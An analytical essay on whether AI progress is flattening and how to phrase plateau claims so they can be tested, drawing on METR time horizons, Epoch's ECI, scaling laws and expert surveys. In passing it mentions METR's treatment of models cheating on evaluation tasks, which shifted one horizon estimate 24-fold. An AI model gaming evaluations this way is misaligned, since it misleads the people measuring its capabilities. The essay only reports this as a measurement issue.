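In November 2024, news reports suggested that pre-training had begun to bring smaller gains than developers expected. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* discusses the main ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential believer in scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better at programming. OpenAI employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. Developers had filled the gap with text written by AI, which made the new model too similar to older ones.

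The reports included no measurements of loss, so outsiders could not tell whether the scaling law had failed. Sutskever also had a commercial interest in the idea that scale no longer determined which company would lead, because his new company had much less money than its competitors.

Part of the disappointment with Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in early 2025, is explained by its smaller increase in compute. It used 10 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, while GPT-4 used 70 times as much as GPT-3. If returns are logarithmic, as the known scaling law predicts, Orion should have brought only 54% to 64% of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

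The month before, OpenAI's Noam Brown asked at a conference whether anyone would really train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, then said that "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down". This was a claim about budgets, but quoted alone it is easily mistaken for one about returns, namely that larger models stop getting better. Brown's alternative was to let models think for longer. He said that 20 seconds of thought per hand had improved a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

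Sutskever didn't predict an end to progress either. He said researchers were back in an "age of wonder and discovery" and that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever. Obsolete likewise distinguished a plateau in pre-training from a wall for deep learning as a whole, and described o1 as a possible way forward. It still forecast slower progress than in the dozen years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom.

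Yearly progress sped up instead, as developers put more compute into RL and longer reasoning. Obsolete had predicted that investment would collapse if deep learning hit a wall, but investment kept rising. Sutskever may have been right about pre-training, but anyone who lengthened their timelines for that reason alone was assuming developers would find nothing else to scale.

### Limits on scaling

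Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 takeaways from the third report, which came out in November 2026. The panel writes that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which shift the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute.

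*Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim about inputs. The study's panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers compute for frontier models too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel is describing a change of method, although the headline makes it sound as if progress is about to stop. It also says the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five if the current pace continues, but it does not predict that the pace will continue.

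The financial constraint isn't visible yet in Anthropic's spending on compute. But the panel warns that AI "is not yet paying its way", and if investors come to agree, they could quickly slow the growth in spending.

The AI100 panel's view is compatible with that of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published the same year by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which is also the home of AI100. The *AI Index Report* describes AI's technical advancement as "a story of wonder and speed", and one of its main takeaways is that AI capability is not plateauing. This doesn't contradict the panel, because the report is about how much models improved and the panel was considering what it takes to keep improving them in the same way.

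Different evidence would count against each report. The AI100 report would need revising if developers kept finding enough good data and kept making much larger pre-training runs pay for themselves. The AI Index would need revising if new models stopped beating old ones on tests with plenty of valid problems left to solve. Evidence against one report would not refute the other.

### A slowdown that might come too late

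In 2026 Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" for yearly AI progress, with at most a modest slowdown before then, because he expects the poor returns to compute to matter more as spending grows. He thought some gains were still to come, since developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and had enough compute for another tenfold increase after that. He expects scaling to matter substantially less than people had assumed, perhaps half as much, but he doesn't claim that progress will run at a fixed fraction of its old speed.

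Ord and Amodei agree that returns to compute are logarithmic, though they sound like opponents. Amodei uses this to explain why an AI company shouldn't put all its compute into training. In his example, raising the share for training from 50% to 70% gives 1.4 times as much training compute, which improves the model only slightly. In the five-claim example, that would add about 2 ECI points, or seven weeks of progress.

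Their forecasts can also both come true. Suppose that in February 2026 the country of geniuses was two years away at the current pace, and that the pace of progress halves in January 2027, a stronger claim than Ord's. Eleven months pass at full speed, and the remaining 13 months' worth of progress takes 26 months. The milestone arrives in March 2029, only a month outside Amodei's three-year range. If it was instead six years away at the current pace, the same slowdown would delay it by about five years. The distance to the milestone therefore matters at least as much as whether progress slows.

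Ord expects METR's time horizons to keep growing, partly through higher spending on inference, so longer horizons alone would not change his mind. He would also have to see progress keep its pace through 2027 and 2028 without the cost of a task growing faster than its length. Amodei says his main doubt about his own forecast is whether skills learned on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to other work. If models kept improving at mathematics and programming but not at planning research, that would be evidence against his forecast long before 2036.

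### Limits without dates

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argues that every exponential eventually hits a limit. AI companies reply that new S-curves can take over from old ones. Romero answers that the combined curve must also level off unless new S-curves never run out. He concedes that humanity might not survive long enough to see that happen.

Given that concession, his argument implies nothing about timelines. In February 2026, the best model's time horizon at 80% success needed about seven more doublings to reach a working month. A limit after five more doublings would prevent that and a limit after fifty would not, but we can't tell from the general argument which to expect.

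Romero's main example is Anthropic's revenue, which he thinks is doing badly compared with its earlier trend. Starting from $10 billion and growing tenfold a year, revenue would equal all human wages in less than four years, so its growth would have to slow by about 2029 even if models kept improving as fast as before. Growth can also slow much sooner if customers adopt slowly, choose a competitor, or want more than the company's data centres can supply. Forecasters who use revenue to track capability need to rule out these explanations before they lengthen their timelines.

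### Objections to the method

Other sceptics can accept the capability charts and still expect long timelines. Patel describes an objection he associates with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though he isn't sure Sutton would put it this way. The objection is that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser, so if today's models need them, developers may be scaling the wrong thing.

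Amodei replies that the practice environments are meant to produce general skills. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and its abilities carried over poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects RL to become general in the same way as the range of tasks widens. He agrees it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people need far fewer, but guesses that this won't matter.

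Patel's own doubts are about whether models can learn on the job. A video editor who has worked for him for six months knows his taste and his audience. A model does a "seven-out-of-ten" job of choosing clips, but he can't coach it to improve as he would an employee. Amodei thinks a model could learn much of this by reading the history of past edits, and estimates that AI will match such an editor in one to three years.

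Patel and Amodei disagree about which level matters. Time horizons could keep doubling while models remained unable to learn a job from months of feedback. Replacing that editor would then be far off, even though no curve had flattened. Patel would have reason to change his mind if a model reached an experienced editor's standard through ordinary feedback, without special training for the job. Amodei would have reason to change his if models with much longer memories still needed new training for each kind of work.

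Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has made both kinds of objection. He coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns, as Obsolete recounts. If he meant the returns in the scaling laws, they had been diminishing from the start, and if he meant yearly progress, the acceleration since 2024 counts against him. He also criticizes METR's chart on the grounds that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. That objection doesn't depend on the chart's slope, so further growth in the time horizon wouldn't refute it.

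### A disagreement about real work

Amodei and the writer Ramez Naam disagree about how soon AI agents will be able to do most of AI companies' own technical work without help. The companies can measure how much of this work agents do.

Amodei distinguishes several stages of automation in programming. In the first, AI can write 90% of the code, and in the next, all of it. AI can then do 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up the computers, and later all of the tasks they do today. At a further stage, demand for software engineers falls by 90%. He says that Anthropic has passed the first stage but calls it a very weak criterion. He forecasts start-to-finish programming within two years of the interview, which means by February 2028.

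Naam argues that forecasts of very capable AI in the near future are based on benchmarks, and that evidence from real work, such as the slow growth of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, contradicts them.

Amodei and Naam rely on evidence from different companies. Amodei says the productivity gains within Anthropic are unambiguous, because the company is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. Patel counters with a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less so. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Amodei could be right about Anthropic while Naam is right about OpenAI, although it would be surprising if two leading developers differed that much for long.

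OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough test of Amodei's two-year forecast. If its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks keeps rising along a logistic curve as fast as it did from March to October 2026, it will reach 90% around the end of January 2028, almost exactly when the two years end. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks gives nearly the same date.

If the rates stall well below 90% while researchers delegate the same mix of tasks, Amodei would have to accept that real work lags further behind benchmarks than he thought. If they continue on their current trend and the 80% horizon grows from minutes to days, Naam would have to accept that the gap was temporary. Comparable figures from Anthropic would test Amodei's forecast more directly, since research tasks at OpenAI aren't the same as software engineering at Anthropic.

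## How to state a flattening claim so that it can be checked

Readers can test Amodei's forecast about programming because he named a kind of work and a time limit. Most statements about flattening are less specific. Someone who says in December 2026 that "AI will plateau by 2028" could still claim to be right two years later, even if time horizons had grown 64-fold, by pointing to slower revenue growth or a saturated benchmark. A version that could fail looks like this:

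> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, the highest score on Epoch AI's public ECI will rise by less than 7 points, compared with about 15 points a year since April 2024. Any model on sale to the public counts, whatever it costs to run. The starting and ending scores both come from the last edition of the index that Epoch AI publishes before 1 March 2028. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the claim is void. The claim's estimated probability is 15%.

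The 15% is only an illustration. The claim has nine parts:

| Part | In this claim | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and unit | ECI, in points | The same progress can be linear in points and exponential in hours |
| Horizontal axis | Calendar time | Yearly progress can slow while returns to compute hold |
| What is held fixed | Public sale, but not cost | Higher spending per answer can hide a slowdown |
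| Baseline and window | 15 points a year since April 2024 | An earlier start would give a lower baseline |
| Kind and size of flattening | Yearly gain falls by more than half | A slightly lower growth rate and a full stop have different consequences |
| Dates | Calendar year 2027 | A claim with no deadline can't fail |
| Data source | One named edition of the index | Different versions give different scores |
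| Rule for a broken measure | Void if publication stops | Otherwise each side will choose a convenient substitute |
| Probability | 15% | One outcome can't refute "might", but many forecasts can show whether someone's 15% is too high or too low |

### Choosing the terms

A claim about a time horizon needs to specify the task set and success rate as well as the unit, because two people who agree about every model could otherwise give horizons that differ by a factor of thousands. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but expected 90% horizons on those tasks to be more like hours or days. On METR's broader suite, the best 50% horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours. The range is wider still outside software. METR mentions a horizon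 of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee.

Whoever makes the claim also has to specify which models count. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. Such a release would bend down a trend line drawn through all new models, but not one drawn only through record-setting models. Counting unreleased models can change the result in the other direction, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic.

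Taking both scores from the same edition matters because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift old scores. If Epoch AI changes the unit, the seven-point threshold can be restated as 35% of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic's version of the index can't replace the public one. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

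The threshold needs a wide margin because the record rises in jumps. If four record-setting models a year add about 4 points each, a release that slips from December to January cuts the year's gain from about 16 points to 12. With a threshold of 12 points, that delay would count as a slowdown. With a threshold of 7, two releases would have to slip before the year's gain came close to it.

A forecaster can also state beforehand how much the result should change their mind. Suppose they give a lasting slowdown a 30% chance, and think a gain under 7 points is 60% likely if the slowdown is real and 5% likely if it isn't. Their probability of a lasting slowdown should then rise to 84% if the gain is under 7 points and fall to 15% otherwise. A forecaster who would stay near 30% in both cases doesn't regard the claim as a test of their view.

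### Three vague sentences rewritten

The opening example is a fair version of "AI will plateau by 2028" for a speaker who expects a sharp slowdown. A speaker who expects the level itself to stop rising needs a stronger version:

> From 31 December 2027 to 31 December 2029, the highest ECI score will rise by less than 2 points in total. The baseline implies a rise of about 30 points. Scores will be taken from the last edition before 1 March 2030, and the other terms are as above. The probability of this claim being true is 3%.

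Here, "by 2028" means "before 2028 begins". If the speaker means the end of 2028, the window starts a year later, which is long enough for three doublings of the time horizon at the four-month pace. The threshold is 2 points rather than zero because a small rise could be measurement error, and the window is two years because one long gap between releases could produce a flat year. These precautions mean that nobody could confirm the plateau before 2030.

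"Scaling has hit a wall" is usually a claim about returns, so training compute belongs on the horizontal axis:

> When a developer completes a pre-training run with at least ten times the compute of its previous largest run, the loss on a fixed set of unseen text will fall by less than half as much as the developer's published scaling law predicted before the run. The claim covers the first such run to finish by 31 December 2028 for which the developer publishes the prediction, the compute and the losses of both runs. If there is none, the claim is void. The claim has a probability of 10%.

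Under the corrected constants for the 2022 formula, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP should reduce the loss from about 1.91 to 1.88. The claim would come true if the 10²⁶ FLOP run ended above roughly 1.90, so the developer would have to publish the loss to at least three decimal places. Stating the prediction in advance keeps people from mistaking the bend in the curve that the formula already predicts for a failure of scaling.

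Until recently, such a claim would most likely have been void, because developers kept these figures to themselves. That may be changing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-training improved over time and called on others to do the same. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.91 is a perplexity of about 6.8, and 1.88 is about 6.6. But a chart of perplexity against time isn't enough to settle a claim about returns, because a developer can keep the curve falling by using more compute on each run. Outsiders would also need to know how much compute was behind each point.

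"Progress is still exponential" needs a unit with a true zero, such as hours, and a growth rate that stays constant:

There is a 40% probability that the 50% time horizon on METR's November 2026 task suite will double every 3 to 5½ months from January 2027 to December 2028. The doubling time is measured by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, using the best model of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at each release in that period and METR's standard treatment of cheating. The baseline is a doubling about every four months since 2023. The claim is void if METR reports fewer than 20 such models on that suite by March 2029.

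This claim can fail in either direction. It would be false if the doubling time fell to two months, because progress would then be faster than the exponential the speaker had in mind. A speaker who only means "still fast" should drop the lower limit and say so. A moderate bend in the middle of the two years would not refute the claim, because one year of data is too noisy to separate a real change of pace from chance.

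None of these three claims implies another. Loss could follow its scaling law while yearly progress halved for lack of money. The time horizon on METR's suite could keep doubling while performance on real work improved much more slowly, as Naam argues it has.

### What a slower trend does to a timeline

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the milestone is a month of work, or 167 hours. The horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, which is log₂ 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. The arrival date depends on the kind of flattening:

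| Path from 16 hours | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 14 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 30% longer than the last | 19 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 24 |
| ECI rises 7 points a year, with 5 points per doubling | 29 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 14 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours | 22 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | Never |

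The S-curves all start with a current doubling time of four months. A ceiling of 1,000 hours barely affects the date of this milestone, while a ceiling of 200 hours delays it about as much as a slowdown to seven-month doubling. Those last two cases differ for a milestone of 300 hours, which the steady seven-month trend reaches in 30 months and the curve with the 200-hour ceiling never reaches.

A slowdown that starts later delays the milestone less. If the horizon doubles every four months for a year and the ECI's pace then drops to 7 points a year, only 0.4 doublings remain before the milestone, which arrives after 15 months instead of 14. The claim "progress will halve in 2028" might therefore add more than a year to one forecaster's timeline and almost nothing to another's.

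Even "a month" needs a definition. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses 43,830 minutes, a calendar month including nights and weekends. That is about 730 hours, or 4.4 working months. Reaching 730 hours from 16 hours takes 5.5 doublings, which would take 22 months at a four-month doubling time and 39 months at a seven-month doubling time.

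A forecaster who is unsure which path is right can give each a probability. With 60% on four-month doubling, 30% on seven-month doubling and 10% on a ceiling of 100 hours, the median arrival is 14 months away, with a 10% chance of no arrival at all. There is no average date, because one of the outcomes has no date. People who compare only medians will miss a disagreement about the ceiling.

### How soon the data could show it

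One of METR's 95% intervals for a single model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. A trend that doubles every four months gains 0.25 doublings a month, and one that doubles every seven months gains 0.143. The gap between them grows by 0.107 doublings a month, so it takes about 25 months to become as wide as the interval.

After half that time, the gap is half as wide as the interval, so a measurement of a model on the slower trend would rule out the faster one in about half of cases. After the full 25 months, it would do so in about 97% of cases. These figures assume that everyone agrees on where the trends started and that errors are symmetrical on a log scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 12. With errors that large, the wait would be 34 months.

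A single result can therefore wrongly suggest that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought this result did much to make progress seem to be accelerating, but argued that the acceleration might be a statistical artifact. He quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

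Many models together do better, because errors that are independent partly cancel. An analyst who fits a line through all of them doesn't depend on any one result, nor on knowing where the trend started. If the models are spread evenly over the period and each has the narrower interval, the time needed to separate the two trends with 97% reliability is:

| Number of models | Months needed |
|---|---|
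| 2 | 36 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 40 | 13 |

Quadrupling the number of models from 10 to 40 only halves the wait. With 20 models over 24 months and a true doubling time of four months, the estimate would usually fall between 3.4 and 4.8 months, so the rewritten claim about exponential progress requires 20 models and allows estimates from 3 to 5½ months. Twenty models is a demanding requirement, since Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 for their analysis of METR's entire record.

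Errors that affect every model alike, such as those from slow human testers, don't cancel, but most shift the whole line without changing its slope. METR notes that comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate error bars suggest, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's method treats as exactly known. This widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

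So METR's data can support a claim about a doubling time much better than a claim about a level. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at the four-month pace, and could determine whether "the horizon will reach 167 hours by March 2028" comes out true or false. The same error would barely affect the claim that "the horizon will double every four months".

The exception is an error that grows with task length. If METR's testers on hard tasks were more skilled than those on easy ones, the human times for hard tasks would be too short and the slope would be too shallow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. The uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can also tilt a line, but their conversion from human time to difficulty is close to linear elsewhere. A claim about horizons of several hours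 avoids that range.

These waiting times make some questions nearly useless. One prediction market asked, *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* for at least a four-month period before 2026? In four months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows twofold, and one that doubles every six months grows 1.6-fold. With errors as large as in the example above, two measurements four months apart would show a doubling time longer than six months more than a third of the time, even if the true doubling time were four months. The question also allowed any four-month period, so measurement error had several chances to produce a "yes". The traders' 84% may have been sensible, but a "yes" would have been weak evidence that progress had slowed.

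### The Forecasting Research Institute's questions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

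The question specifies the measure, the success rate, the source and the deadline. The summary also gives a starting value, so we can calculate the trend the answers imply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months.

The same experts gave 2030 as the median year in which a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, so reaching the milestone in mid-2030 would mean nearly three years per doubling. Together, the two medians imply a severe slowdown that begins in 2027, although neither question was about one. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies about 15 months per doubling. Some of the gap may come from wording, since "eight hours or more" could include tasks of several weeks, which are harder than tasks of exactly eight hours. Forecasters can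 check their own forecasts for unstated claims about the pace of progress by converting every milestone into a doubling time.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Anyone who kept a forecast of 3.4 hours after that date was predicting an increase of about 18 minutes in nearly eight months. METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish such a small gain from none.

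The summary omits what happens if METR changes its tasks, which it did in November, and how to treat cheating. The treatment of cheating alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated 50% horizon by a factor of 24. The institute publishes fuller question details separately.

The survey asks when more than half its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. By its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This question doesn't depend on any benchmark, so it can't saturate. But it measures opinion, so the date could change if the panel changes or if its members read the definition more or less strictly.

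Probabilities also need to be stated with their conditions. The experts' median year is 2050, assuming the panel agrees before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median is about 2057, if we interpolate between the published 50% and 75% points.

### Forecasts that depend on a comparable number

In an informal poll in late 2025, METR's staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours at the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Both estimates, quoted in a discussion of the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, were conditional on METR still reporting something analogous to its existing metric, because the staff knew they might run out of long tasks.

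The condition protects the forecast from a broken measure, but it also excludes some of the most interesting cases. The staff put the chance of a comparable number at roughly 60%. Their forecasts imply a 41% chance that METR would report a comparable number above 16 hours, a 19% chance that it would report a lower one, and a 40% chance of no comparable number. The poll is therefore compatible with anything from a 41% to an 81% chance that the true horizon exceeds 16 hours. If the measure breaks mainly when models improve quickly, most of the 40% consists of cases where the horizon is long.

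Under a similar rule, the market may resolve "N/A", which cancels all bets, if METR stops publishing a headline result and its new evaluations are too different to compare with its mid-2025 estimates. This is better than no rule, but someone still has to judge what is too different. That judgement became harder on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations. The new time-horizon chart includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

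Some of the new tasks call for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. If a new suite contains more such tasks than the old one, a model can have a shorter horizon on the new suite without being any worse. The drop from the last point on the old chart to the first point on the new one would then look like flattening.

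Linking the two suites is a better rule than cancelling. If METR tests ten models on both suites and their horizons on the new one are, say, 40% shorter on average, a forecaster can multiply an old threshold by 0.6. This works only if the ratio is similar for weak and strong models. If it isn't, the old and new trends have different slopes, and a claim about doubling times should use data from only one suite.

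Percentiles would also improve these forecasts, because a forecaster who gives only a single number can call almost any result close. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a range of 15 to 40 hours, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so a result of 12 hours would be a miss on the low side, while 20 hours would be within the range.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration of AI progress, which amounts to a sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. Testing whether the pace has halved requires the same choices. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz recounts that in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's report, the threshold had already been crossed.

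Both could be right. Anthropic was assessing one released model in July, while METR's data included unreleased models that finished training as late as October. Beyond the difference in dates, the outcome depends on several terms that "a sustained doubling" leaves open:

- **The size of the doubling.** METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of two, and its 95% interval leaves plenty of room on both sides.
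- **The share caused by AI.** METR's figures imply that AI itself multiplied the pace by only about 1.6, or by 2.1 if the whole speed-up was 2.8, the top of the interval.
- **The baseline.** METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher, the 1.9 becomes 1.5.
- **The breakpoint.** Starting the new trend line one model later once changed the result from 1.9 to 4.3.
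- **The meaning of "sustained".** The speed-up had lasted about a year by October 2026. Whether that is enough depends on a minimum duration.

A version that anyone with the data could apply might require the lower end of the interval to stay above two for twelve months, measured against a fixed baseline and with a breakpoint chosen in advance. This test would be slow to trigger, so a company that uses the threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards may prefer to act once the central estimate passes two and accept some false alarms.

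### The OECD's scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues give four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 and define each by what happens to task length. They start from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months:

| Scenario | Definition for software tasks |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The horizon levels off at double its current length, about 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
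| Progress Continues | The horizon keeps doubling every seven months |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

These definitions are far easier to check than those in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which sorts its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. In the slow group, AI outperforms people at "a minority of cognitive tasks". Without a list of tasks, two readers could disagree about whether the same systems in 2030 fit that description.

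In the OECD's numbers, "slows" means that the horizon's growth rate falls while its yearly gain in hours keeps rising. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the horizon follows a power law in time, with an exponent of about 2.6. It would be about 7 hours after one year, 15 after two, 26 after three and 43 after four, so the yearly gain would rise from under 5 hours to about 17. By the five-point rule, the yearly gain on the ECI would shrink from about 8 points to 3½.

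In Progress Accelerates, each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last: 7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on. These times never add up to more than 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues sensibly avoid this by not extrapolating past a task length of one month, where they assume the metric stops being useful. They call the 10% relatively arbitrary and report that the scenario would come about in 2027 with 30% and in 2034 with 3%.

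AI had already passed the paper's numerical ceiling for a stall in software when the paper came out in February 2026. The paper used information up to October 2025, and in December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of nearly five hours. However, the paper describes its projections as illustrative and defines the scenarios more broadly, with scores for nine abilities that include robotics and social interaction. Someone could still argue that progress had stalled in most of those. A scenario with several measures needs a rule for how to judge it when some show a stall and others don't.

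Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future too uncertain, so no outcome by 2030 can show that the paper was over- or underconfident. They also define a stall broadly enough that it could result from technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or policy. That is reasonable for governments preparing for any kind of slowdown, but a stall defined this way could not settle an argument about returns to compute.

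### Deliberate pauses

A deliberate slowdown has become a realistic possibility. In 2026 Amodei called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

Whether a pause should count depends on what the claim is for. Someone planning for the arrival of AI that can do a month's work needs to know when it will arrive, so a pause counts like any other delay. Someone arguing that current methods have reached their limits can't cite a curve that flattened because developers stopped training. A forecaster can serve both purposes by giving the probability with and without a pause. If there is a 25% chance of a pause, and the chance of a gain under 7 ECI points is 50% with a pause and 10% without one, the overall chance of such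 a gain is 20%. The planner needs the 20% figure, while the 10% figure is the one relevant to technical limits.

"Pause" then needs its own definition, such as at least two of the three leading developers publicly halting the training of their most capable models for 60 days or more. A short pause wouldn't decide the outcome in the opening example. At 15 points a year, three months without progress would still leave a gain of about 11 points, and progress would have to stop for more than six months to bring the gain below 7.

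Developers can also hold back releases while they keep training. The public index would then flatten even though capability was still rising, and the next release could bring a sudden jump. A claim about capability should therefore be based on when models finished training, if developers disclose it, and a claim about what users can buy should be based on when models were released.

Extending the deadline by the length of the pause isn't quite neutral, because researchers can keep improving their methods while large training runs are on hold, so progress may be unusually fast afterwards. Cancelling the claim has the same drawback as cancelling it for a broken measure. Developers are most likely to pause when progress alarms them, so the claims cancelled would mostly be those made when the technology was advancing fastest.

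Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing progress. If developers agreed on how fast it could fall and kept to the agreement, the perplexity curve would show the pace they had chosen. Testing for a wall would then require knowing how much compute was used to train each model. A developer that was holding back would reach the agreed perplexity with less compute than it had available, while one that had hit a wall would need more than its scaling law predicted.
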